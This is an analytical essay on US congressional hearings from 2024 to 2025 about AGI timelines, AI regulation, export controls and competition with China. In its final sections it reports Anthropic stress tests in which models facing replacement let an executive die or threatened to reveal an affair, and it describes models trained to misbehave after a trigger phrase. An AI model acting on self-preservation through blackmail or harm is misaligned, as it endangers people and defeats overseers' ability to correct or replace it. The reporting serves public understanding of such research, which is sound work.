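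Harris said people in at least two of the largest technology companies told a story in which regulators were a bear chasing the companies. In their story, the bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only needs to stay ahead of one competitor with a worse safety record. He also said lobbyists in California persuaded legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", after chief executives had publicly asked for regulation.

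These accounts came from three companies and agreed closely, which makes the pattern believable even though all four witnesses had been critical of the industry. They also help explain why short timelines worried Toner and Saunders so much. If a release date determines how much safety work a company does, faster progress leaves less time for that work just as the models become more dangerous.

Blumenthal also asked about whistleblowers. Saunders described the agreement that OpenAI had given departing employees, and said legal protection should cover risks to society as well as suspected crimes. Toner agreed that existing law might not protect someone who reported a danger that was still legal, the gap the Right to Warn signatories had identified. Blumenthal called her point "really important".

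### Blumenthal on whether to wait for a date

Near the end, Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether regulation would hold back innovation. Saunders said the greatest threat to innovation was a disaster, and gave the example of nuclear power after Chernobyl. He favoured a system in which developers test each model for specific dangerous abilities and face extra requirements only when a model has them. He argued that companies should know those requirements well in advance, because otherwise they would have to choose between a product that had cost billions of dollars and an unresolved safety concern.

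Several companies had already adopted voluntary versions. Like the threshold Altman had proposed in 2023, such a system would not require predicting when AGI would arrive, but it would depend on reliable tests. Toner had written that the science of measuring AI's risks was extremely immature, and Saunders thought OpenAI might miss dangerous abilities in future models.

Blumenthal then said he would not ask the "64 billion question" of when AI would be as smart as people, though he invited the witnesses to answer it if they wished. Saunders, Harris and Mitchell answered, but Toner, who had already said she did not know, did not.

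Blumenthal sided with Harris. He said the date "isn't that important and it shouldn't be that important", because people were already suffering from abuses of AI. He had discussed some of them earlier in the hearing, including a survey in which one in 10 older children and teenagers said that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other young people. He added that if somebody told him there was no need to worry about human-level AI for five or 10 years, he "wouldn't believe that person anyway", because the consequences of being wrong would be so disastrous. He compared this with pandemics, saying that a century had passed between the great influenza and Covid, but the next outbreak could have come after five years.

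This differed from his opening statement, which had used a prediction of one to three years as a reason to hurry. The later argument is better because it would hold even if every short forecast turned out to be wrong, and it doesn't require a senator to choose between Toner's two groups of insiders. A serious danger justifies precautions in case those who say it is distant are wrong, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But its seriousness is no reason to disbelieve them.

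## Helen Toner and Sam Altman before Congress in May 2025

Toner and Altman returned to Congress in May 2025, when Donald Trump was president again and Republicans chaired the committees that had invited them. Toner testified on 7 May to a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets. Altman testified on 8 May to the Senate Commerce Committee about computing power and competition with China. Both presented forecasts of AGI within a few years, which Toner used to argue that the government should watch AI companies more closely and Altman to argue that it should help them build faster.

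### Toner's two to five years

Toner told the subcommittee that the chief executives of the leading AI companies claimed "they'll get this far within the next 2-5 years". She said this was "not just marketing hype", because many top researchers agreed. In the printed record of the hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), her previous sentence defines both AGI and superintelligence, so a listener might have thought "this far" covered both. She was clearer in her written statement, which her Georgetown research centre, CSET, put online. There she wrote that the executives expected to reach AGI in two to five years and planned to pursue superintelligence after that.

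In September 2024, Toner said that many people in AI companies expected AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take only one to three. In her 2025 testimony, she left out the longer range and reported what chief executives said instead of what their staff believed, so the omission doesn't prove that opinion inside the companies had shifted by a decade.

The newer claim was easier to check because a footnote in Toner's written statement quoted three named people. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Altman thought AGI would "probably" come during Trump's term. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought it was "probably three to five years away". Toner kept this uncertainty in her written statement, where she said the executives thought AGI would "likely" arrive in that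 period, but she left it out when she spoke.

As in 2024, Toner gave no estimate of her own. She acknowledged that two to five years might be too optimistic, but argued that the possibility of human-level AI "anytime in the foreseeable future" was reason enough to act.

Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, introduced Toner through her work at Georgetown and at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Neither of them said aloud that she had sat on OpenAI's board, so members who had not read her statement may not have known why she was worth listening to on this point.

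### Keeping models secure and companies open

Issa began the hearing by warning that Congress could not require companies to disclose trade secrets "under the guise of transparency". He said such disclosures would discourage innovation and help foreign adversaries. Toner mainly argued that Congress could have both security and transparency, because the information companies most needed to protect was mostly different from what the public most needed to see.

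Toner wanted companies to protect their models, their datasets, and the algorithms used to create the models. A thief with these could copy a system without paying to develop it. She also wanted companies to be more open about their tests of what new systems could do, the goals they trained those systems to pursue, how they managed risks, and how they used AI internally. She wanted protection for whistleblowers too. If information needed both protection and disclosure, a company could send it to the government through a secure channel, or let independent auditors inspect it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

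Her five recommendations were:

- Congress should fund and expand voluntary security work between the government and AI companies, including sharing intelligence about threats and testing models for dangerous abilities.
- It should use existing powers or create new ones to learn more about the most advanced systems, and check whether companies were keeping their voluntary promises.
- It should invest in secure hardware and data centres.
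- It should consider letting companies cooperate on safety and security without breaking competition law, and making it easier for them to vet and monitor staff.
- Members should press companies about their cybersecurity.

John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the best reason for caution about disclosure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had since been revoked, would have required some companies to tell the government how they protected their models. Villasenor argued that hackers would break into any database of those answers and use it as a list of targets. Toner's proposal to let auditors work inside the companies would largely avoid this problem, because the government wouldn't have to collect the most sensitive details in one place.

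The short forecast strengthened Toner's case for security, since a model close to AGI would be far more valuable to a thief than a chatbot. But it also made some of her recommendations look slow. New kinds of secure hardware might not be ready in two years, though members could question companies about their promises right away.

### What House members asked

Most of the questions were about theft, court cases, export controls and immigration. None of the nine members who spoke asked about AGI or the forecast. Robertson (2025), in *US Congress warns of AI trade secret vulnerability to China*, reported that the hearing was part of the House's "China Week" and that some members hinted at action to limit Chinese firms' access to AI.

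Several members took up Toner's policy advice. Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether the danger of falling behind China was a good argument against regulation. Toner said, as she had in 2024, that it wasn't, but she warned against a fixed checklist that officials could not adapt as the technology changed. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked what transparency would involve. She said some information could go to the public, some only to the government, and some only to outside auditors. She did not necessarily want companies to disclose their training data.

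Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was wary of government action, asked whether companies should have to take part in the security programmes she wanted to expand. "No, most likely not," Toner said. Issa later went further. He suggested that access to the most powerful chips created a bargain in which companies "really must work with the government" to protect what they built with them, and no witness objected.

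Toner disagreed with Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, about China. Jensen called export controls futile and described the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's success as "straight-up stealing". Toner thought the controls showed signs of being a huge success. She said that DeepSeek had trained its best-known system on chips bought before the United States tightened the rules in 2023, and that its chief executive had called a lack of computing power his biggest limitation. She acknowledged that DeepSeek had probably trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but said that many American developers used the same technique and that DeepSeek's engineers had made real innovations.

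Another witness, the cybersecurity executive Nicholas Andersen, also gave a range of two to five years, but he was estimating the time left to close dangerous security gaps before the United States risked losing its lead, not when AGI would arrive.

After the hearing Issa sent written questions to the other four witnesses. The House Judiciary Committee lists none for Toner.

### Altman's confidence and Brockman's estimate

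Altman's AGI forecast was firmer than anything he had told Congress in 2023. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident that we'll reach [AGI] during President Trump's time in office". Trump's term was due to end in January 2029, less than four years after the hearing.

He contrasted this with an estimate from his co-founder Greg Brockman. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chaired the Commerce Committee, had held his first hearing on AI in 2016. According to Altman's statement, Brockman testified there that AGI was probably "between 10 and 100 years away", or between 2026 and 2116. AGI in 2028 would fit both forecasts, but OpenAI had become more certain about the timing. Altman now expected AGI before the next president took office, whereas Brockman had allowed that nobody in the room might live to see it.

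Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard by requiring systems to outperform people. Altman's description does not specify how many fields or how complex the problems must be. A company with so much freedom to decide what counts can be more confident of reaching its target.

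Altman cited three trends as evidence. The most important was that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This means that if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand. Progress therefore becomes extremely expensive, and is worth paying for only if each step is much more valuable than the last. Altman said OpenAI believed this, but he supported only the claim about resources, by pointing to the precision of scaling laws.

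He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI fell about tenfold each year, and that the time computers needed to beat people at a new benchmark test had shrunk from 20 years to one or two. These are good reasons to expect better and cheaper AI, but they don't show how far away AGI is, because a system can master each new test soon after researchers write it and still be unable to do a job that no test covers.

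Some of Altman's other predictions were easier to check. He predicted that in 2025 OpenAI would release tools for sophisticated software engineering and agents that could help run a business. He said AI "may" produce a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 by designing experiments, and robots "could" take over routine physical tasks in 2027.

Altman did not read any of this aloud, so the AGI forecast was in the record but not in the speech senators heard. He departed from his script to talk about growing up in St. Louis as a "computer nerd", and said he hoped a child in his old attic was now using ChatGPT to plan a company. The Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that none of the 22 senators present asked about the forecast in their first turns. Cruz had been present for Brockman's estimate and was well placed to ask what had changed, but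 he asked about China and Europe instead.

Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, recalled Altman telling him a year earlier that AI could eliminate 70% of jobs or more, and asked how the industry would help. Altman said the potential speed of the change set it apart from earlier technological revolutions, but that he didn't think anyone "knows exactly how fast this is going to go". He sounded much less certain than in his written statement. He thought the best preparation was to give people AI tools early so that society could adapt as the technology improved.

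John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the "singularity", the point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow. Altman said that AI tools would start helping to create their successors, which some people called the singularity and others called "take off". He urged "humility and some caution". Fetterman then praised the witnesses and did not return to the subject.

### What Altman asked for

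Altman wrote, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it." The day before the hearing, he had visited a data centre under construction in Abilene, Texas, which was part of Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI and its partners. If better AI requires ever greater resources, as his scaling argument implies, a company that wants AGI by 2029 needs buildings, chips and electricity quickly.

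Altman gave energy the highest priority. He predicted that robots would eventually make chips and network equipment cheap, so the cost of AI would fall towards the cost of the power needed to run it. He wanted faster permits and much more generation, probably from natural gas in the short term and later, he hoped, from advanced nuclear fission and fusion. He mentioned his work with Helion, a fusion company, which gave him a personal interest in these policies.

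Altman wanted as much of the supply chain as possible in the United States, including factories for chips, networking equipment and server racks. He asked for immigration rules that would let the best researchers come to American companies. He wanted legal certainty about training models, and warned against data limits that foreign competitors did not face. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that this data was the product of human creativity, and suggested to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that companies simply wanted to pay as little as possible for it.

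Altman asked for a single "light touch" federal framework for regulation. He told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules. When Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, he said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes. Altman later said he worried that officials would set standards too early, but that he would accept the government adopting standards the industry had already worked out.

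In 2023 Altman had proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the European Union's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

Cruz had worded the question so that it was hard to answer any other way, and Altman did not reject every rule. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that regulation should depend on risk. He also told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had asked about voluntary evaluations, that external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. But he did not ask Congress to require such evaluations or renew his request for a licensing agency.

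### A race to win customers

Before any witness spoke, Cruz told members that the United States had to "beat China in the AI race" and could choose between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". He credited the American internet industry's success to light regulation in the 1990s, and promised a bill to create a regulatory "sandbox" that would remove barriers to using AI. He complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported government testing and guidance. After the hearing, he said that losing to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

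Democrats mostly accepted that there was a race but disagreed about how to win it. Cantwell wanted technical standards, research funding and a "tech NATO" of five technologically advanced democracies. She thought Trump's tariffs were making enemies of the countries the United States needed. Schatz said the race was also about American values, and nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, called AI a matter of national and economic security, and wanted the United States to set standards before other countries imposed theirs.

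Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what the race was for. Smith had said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live outside China and the United States. Altman agreed that other countries should use American products at every level, from chips to ChatGPT. He thought the United States was ahead, though not by "a huge amount of time".

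This race for customers had little to do with Altman's forecast, since a country can win customers gradually and win some back if it falls behind. If AGI was less than four years away, senators also needed to know who would build it first, whether anyone could steal it and whether its developers could control it. Toner had raised concerns about theft and control in the House the day before. In the Senate, the risk of losing control came up mainly as a joke, when Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, said the witnesses' presence made him worry less about the Terminator films.

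### Why Altman changed his position

Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that some policy was good, but that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. For example, he said OpenAI had to delay new products in Europe because of a long approval process, and he expected that some safe and useful models would never be available under such rules. He also argued that American influence depended on having the products people most wanted, so rules that held companies back would send customers elsewhere.

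These are reasonable objections to slow or badly designed approval. They are less persuasive as an explanation for abandoning licensing altogether, because it was already obvious in 2023 that an agency might be slow.

The political setting had changed as well. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described Altman's audience as "largely friendly and deferential". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was harsher in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He accused Altman of a "pivot to jingoism" and of opposing all meaningful regulation, and guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the mood in Washington. He also quoted the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who asked "What changed?" after contrasting the word "disastrous" with Altman's request for a licensing agency two years earlier.

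Mowshowitz argued that Altman's phrase "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" meant no regulation at all. That goes a little too far, since a federal framework could require companies to publish test results without delaying a release. But Altman didn't propose this or any other specific safety requirement, so senators could not tell what he would accept. His motives are less clear. He may have sincerely changed his mind about regulation while also knowing that Cruz's committee could help OpenAI get electricity and permits.

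Altman's own forecast is the biggest difficulty for his new position. In 2023 he told senators that the government should introduce licences as the technology approached AGI. By May 2025 he was confident that AGI was less than four years away, which made the case for licensing stronger by his 2023 standard.

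## The June 2025 House hearing on AI competition with China

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic said in oral testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that powerful AI could be "buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". His date was earlier than that of Sam Altman, who had appeared before the Senate seven weeks before. Two outside experts testified with Clark. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that a race to superintelligence endangered every country, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, thought it might be impossible to predict how AI would develop.

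A week before the hearing, the House Select Committee on China said in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that it would examine how the United States could outpace authoritarian governments in AI. Fourteen members spoke over 100 minutes. According to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), four of them used the terms AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI). None of the 14 asked Clark how he had arrived at his date.

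### Clark's date

Clark gave no argument for the date in his opening statement. The closest he came to evidence was in the addendum to his written testimony, which described a test of whether one AI model could speed up the training of another. Clark reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6, released in October 2024, achieved a median speedup of about 26%. Claude Opus 4, released seven months later, achieved 200%, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. Such a large gain in seven months is some reason to expect AI to contribute to its own development soon. But this was a single task that Anthropic chose and scored itself, and Clark included the figures to show that China's DeepSeek, whose updated R1 model achieved 8.5%, was behind.

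Clark's wording changed during the morning. In his opening statement, he said powerful AI "could" be buildable by early 2027. He then told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so". He gave Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, a timeline of "single-digit years". He told Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, that Congress should be ready "in 3 or 4 years or so" to discuss how truly powerful systems were changing society. By his own forecast, those systems might have existed for about two years by then. Finally, he told Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

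He never gave a probability, so members could not tell whether early 2027 was his best guess or the earliest date he thought realistic.

### What Clark asked for

Clark first asked for stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China, his main way of extending the American lead in AI. "This all runs through compute," he said, meaning the computing power needed to build and run AI. Anthropic had found DeepSeek's R1 models about six months behind the best American systems of the time on some security-related tests. If powerful AI was 18 months away, a lead of that size would give the United States only half a year with it before a Chinese company caught up.

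He also wanted Congress to fund more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, for security risks and for behaviour that a model's developers had not intended. In his addendum, Clark reported that DeepSeek's updated model seemed to be approaching the best American systems on some public tests, but not on Anthropic's unpublished tests. Developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen, which is a good reason for the government to write its own tests and keep them private.

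His third request was that federal agencies adopt AI faster. Officials had to approve each new version of a model separately, which left agencies months behind, so he proposed that they approve whole "model families". He also estimated that the country needed 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. Before the hearing he had told a reporter that China was "building tons of nuclear plants", according to Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025).

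In September, Clark used his forecast to oppose the Trump administration's decision to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) argued that large-scale exports would help China catch up "during the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". The forecast made the decision look urgent because chips delivered in 2025 would be running when those systems arrived.

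Those written answers also weakened one of Clark's contrasts with China. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, had written that DeepSeek's model answered dangerous questions about biological weapons while Claude "consistently" refused them. Clark replied that DeepSeek's R1 had refused 4 of 24 such questions and that two Claude 4 models had refused 13 and 12, which means the Claude models still answered about half. He added that R1's abilities did not create materially new national security risks.

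### Beall's two races

Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. He called the commercial race for economic, military and geopolitical advantage an ancient game "played with new pieces". He described the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems whichever country built them.

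He summed up his advice as "protect, promote, and prepare". To protect American technology, he wanted to stop chip smuggling and cited an estimate that 100,000 advanced chips worth about $2 billion had reached China illegally in the previous year. To promote it, he wanted deregulation, faster military adoption and more sales of American AI abroad. To prepare for ASI, he asked Congress to set up a classified testing programme that would measure how likely people were to lose control of advanced systems or turn them into weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he thought the United States should consider narrow talks with China.

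Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the two countries might need a treaty, but he said neither aloud. He also softened "existential crisis" to "crisis" when he spoke. But only the spoken version included the testing programme, which gave members something they could act on.

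Beall said nobody knew when AGI might arrive, but that there was a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI would arrive before anyone was ready for it. He later described ASI as a theoretical technology that could appear "in the next several years".

Beall's two races are hard to separate because companies use the same chips, researchers and models in both. Faster permits and deregulation would help America commercially, but they would also bring ASI closer. Beall came nearest to resolving this when he told LaHood that each country's relative speed mattered more than its absolute speed. The United States could then be somewhat cautious at home as long as it also slowed China down. This strategy is coherent, but it needs export controls that work, and Beall had just described serious leaks in them.

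### Mahnken on uncertainty and fear

Mahnken, who ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute, made no forecast. Mahnken (2025) wrote in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop, when people would adopt it or what would follow, and he called this a fundamental point. At the hearing, he did not comment on Clark's date, and no member asked him to.

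He thought the United States could fail in two ways. It could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it, or it could carelessly let China keep taking its ideas and data. The first worried him more, and he told Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, that Americans might "tie ourselves in knots worrying about all the things that could happen". He suspected that China was having no similar debate about AI's risks, but gave no evidence.

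Mahnken supported some government action. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked him what terrible mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world". He first named letting the free market rule, because he thought China would take advantage of it, and then overregulation. He supported export controls but expected China to improve despite them, so he also wanted the government to create demand by buying AI for national security.

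One of his concerns didn't depend on AI becoming very capable. He said that the Chinese military treats war as a science with optimal answers, so its commanders might trust an AI plan that was wrong. They could, he said, "not win a war but get into a war". This danger is greatest if people overestimate AI, so a false belief that AGI has arrived could be harmful.

Mahnken's uncertainty is a good objection to any policy that would make sense only if Clark's date were right. But it does not show that slowing down is the greater risk, because if AI is unpredictable, nobody can rule out dangerous systems by early 2027. Mahnken also called China a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if this is true, China could also follow a faster American pace, so speeding up would not by itself secure a lead.

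### Krishnamoorthi's bill and his earlier meeting with Clark

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, raised AGI before any witness spoke. He defined it as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He illustrated it with what he described as a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He then mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI.

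Krishnamoorthi said no AI, American or Chinese, should be on the market "until we know it is safe". He announced he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Clark had asked only for the government to be able to test models, not to keep them off the market. Mowshowitz agreed with Krishnamoorthi's aim but pointed out that nobody knew how to make AGI meet either requirement. Taken literally, such a law would block AGI until researchers learned how.

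Most of his opening statement covered other topics, including a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, Chinese surveillance, immigration and research funding. He also announced a bill with the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, to stop federal agencies using Chinese or Russian AI. The bill got more attention from the general press. The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025), an Associated Press report, led with the bill and did not mention Clark's date or superintelligence.

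Krishnamoorthi asked Clark whether Claude could read a year of someone's diary and work out what the writer had left out. Krishnamoorthi said Clark had "told us in a previous meeting" that he had tried this with entries written after the birth of his child. Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again" and quoted from his newsletter, *Import AI*. At least two members had therefore met Clark before he testified, though neither said whether they had discussed timelines.

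Krishnamoorthi also asked about an Anthropic experiment in which an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it, and let him die when given the opportunity. Clark first explained that researchers deliberately put models in extreme situations to study their behavior. When Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes or no, Clark answered, "Correct."

### The dispute over state laws

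The hearing took place while the Senate was deciding whether to keep a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in President Trump's budget bill. The same day, a group of Republican senators including Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley reportedly asked their leader to remove the moratorium, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

LaHood asked each witness about the moratorium and suggested to Beall that a patchwork of state rules could be a problem. Mahnken wanted more details. Beall said that 5,000 pieces of state legislation would certainly slow American companies down, but that the public wanted protection. He preferred federal rules that would replace state ones. Like Saunders in 2024, he cited nuclear power as a technology that an accident had held back.

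Clark expected transformative technology by the end of 2026, so he answered, "There must be a Federal solution here." He suggested rules on transparency and on the safety and security of AI companies. He feared that without a federal framework, an accident would lead to extreme regulation.

Moulton then made the case for state action. Like several senators in 2023, he said Congress had been far too slow on social media, and he argued that federal lawmakers could learn from what states tried. He saw Clark nodding and invited him to comment. Clark said it was hard to emphasise enough "how short the timeline is to act here". He said a federal framework would be ideal, but in its absence "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level". Moulton hoped Clark's answer would inform his colleagues' votes on the bill.

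Clark used his forecast in an argument about a bill that Congress was about to vote on. A moratorium beginning in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, more than eight years after his date. If he was right, the moratorium would have prevented states from acting when powerful AI arrived, and Congress would have had about 18 months to pass its own rules, which it had not done in the two years since Altman first testified.

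A supporter of the moratorium could accept Clark's date and still oppose state laws, because if the decisive part of a race with China will last only 18 months, delays from conflicting state laws would do the most harm in those months. The disagreement therefore depends less on when powerful AI will arrive than on whether state laws would slow its developers much and whether Congress would act if the states could not. Clark's argument is stronger on the second point, because he preferred federal rules and wanted state laws only if Congress failed to act.

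Six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

### How members understood the race

Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He recalled Beall saying that a global crisis could follow if the United States lost the race, and concluded, "We have got to win." This implied that an American victory would avert the danger. But Beall had said that a crisis could follow if any nation developed ASI, particularly a hostile one, so an American victory might also cause one.

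Johnson also thought that safety and speed conflicted, and asked Clark how much the effort to get safety right might hurt America's chances. Clark compared AI to cars, saying that more people buy them because they have airbags and seat belts. He said Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off. "I want to believe you are right," Johnson replied, and turned to Mahnken, who agreed that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* centred on this exchange.

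Clark's comparison works best for faults that harm the customer. A business will pay more for an AI system that doesn't leak its data, but it gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same system to make a biological weapon. Mowshowitz thought Clark was right about the present but expected far more real trade-offs later, a period that Clark's forecast placed only 18 months away.

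Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". He described a race to ASI whose winner would probably become the superpower of the 21st century and set the rules for everyone else. He asked Clark whether the comparison with the atomic bomb was right. Clark said it was misleading in one way, because private companies had built today's leading AI systems. But he agreed that the most important resources should be in the United States, where the most powerful systems could have full security protection. Neither mentioned that the winner might be unable to control its ASI.

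Torres said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, compared with just over 50 in the United States, and that the budget bill would all but repeal tax credits for clean energy. He argued that solar power was the quickest source to build. Clark said the country should consider every option but would not comment on particular sources. Construction speed was relevant to Clark's timeline because a power plant that takes ten years to build would not help by 2027.

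Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, accused Chinese laboratories of copying American breakthroughs and asked Beall about the biggest threats from espionage and leaks. Beall wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services. He also asked when an AI system would be too dangerous for a company to publish openly. A Chinese developer could download such a model and improve it with the chips it already had, which would undermine the export controls that he and Clark supported.

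Zach Nunn, another Iowa Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation. He warned that the Chinese company Zhipu intended to "lock in Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before the West could. Transformer reported that OpenAI's global affairs team published a nearly identical sentence about Zhipu that week. Nunn or his staff may have read it, or he and OpenAI may have drawn on the same source. His warning, like much of the Senate hearing in May, was about winning customers rather than AGI.

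Moolenaar, the chairman, didn't mention AGI either. He called AI the central technology in "a new Cold War" and asked about chip smuggling, skilled immigration and lessons from nuclear controls. Mahnken told him that those controls had worked well because they covered a well-defined set of technologies and few people had the knowledge. AI is harder to contain because companies sell chips and publish much of their research. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked only about information warfare. Clark confirmed that AI could mass-produce propaganda and wanted companies to keep sharing reports of misuse with the government.

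### International norms and loss of control

Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". He asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable. Mahnken said the world was too far from such an agreement because so much about AI was uncertain, and he thought the United States should begin by leading its allies towards a democratic approach. Beall suggested three subjects on which the United States needed a clear position: autonomous weapons, ASI, and AI that upset the military balance by inventing new missiles or defences. He said ASI could be as far above people as people are above snails.

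Moulton ran out of time and asked Clark to answer in writing. Clark proposed norms of human oversight for high-risk decisions and of safe, transparent development. To promote them, he recommended tighter chip controls, faster adoption of AI by American security agencies, and permanent legal authority for CAISI. He thought chip controls would preserve America's "bargaining position", but he did not answer Moulton's question about how to begin bargaining.

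Tokuda spent most of her time on budget cuts and on whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they used. She then asked the day's most direct question about losing control, which was whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a failure by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AGI or ASI that the whole world would have to deal with. Unlike Torres, she did not assume that the country that built ASI would be able to use it. She had no time left, so she asked for written answers. Clark's published replies address questions from Moulton and Stevens but not hers.

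Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said America could win if government got out of innovators' way. He then said that programmers no longer wrote every rule an AI system followed, and that systems would soon do their own research and development. He asked how the United States could benefit from this while preventing China from doing the same. Clark said intelligence agencies urgently needed to find out whether Chinese systems could do such research. He added that nobody would want an AI that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor.

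Moran also asked Beall for a red line that China must not cross. Beall said the danger began when an AGI-level system could build its own successors. Moran "absolutely" agreed, but ended by repeating that America had to win the race. Nobody asked whether Beall's line also applied to American companies, although the country that wins may be the first to cross it if automated research is the quickest route to more powerful AI.

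### Whether Clark understated the danger

Mowshowitz was pleased that members had asked such questions. He quoted Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz thought Clark said many helpful things but repeatedly declined to tell members how bad the situation was, and he accused Anthropic of strategically hiding what it knew.

Dunn asked about an experiment that Clark had described in his opening statement. Anthropic had made Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Dunn found it disturbing that his computer might one day use his banking data against him. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" he asked.

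Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies did this kind of research, published it and increasingly worked on it with the government. Dunn asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that a developer could train a model to misbehave only after a trigger word or phrase, and that checking one model for this would take a team about a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

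Dunn had good reason to be unsatisfied, because publishing research about a danger does not remove it. Clark had also claimed in his opening statement that the United States could manage such behaviour "at home" but not in China. Yet he had just said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and he did not explain how any company had solved the problem.

Clark was even more guarded about jobs. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked which workers were most at risk. He replied that people were using AI heavily for programming and paperwork, and that it mostly made them more productive, though there would be "other impacts" in the future. Khanna said unemployment among young graduates was 15% and asked what to do about it. Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies and, when Khanna asked for other ideas, said data had to come first.

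Mowshowitz objected that Amodei, Clark's chief executive, had publicly predicted AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Clark did not mention this prediction, even though Tokuda had raised Amodei's idea of a tax on AI revenue to offset the economic disruption. Beall, not Clark, told Khanna that people might become "unemployable" as well as unemployed. Clark is hardest to defend here, because members asked him directly and Amodei had already given a much more alarming answer in public.

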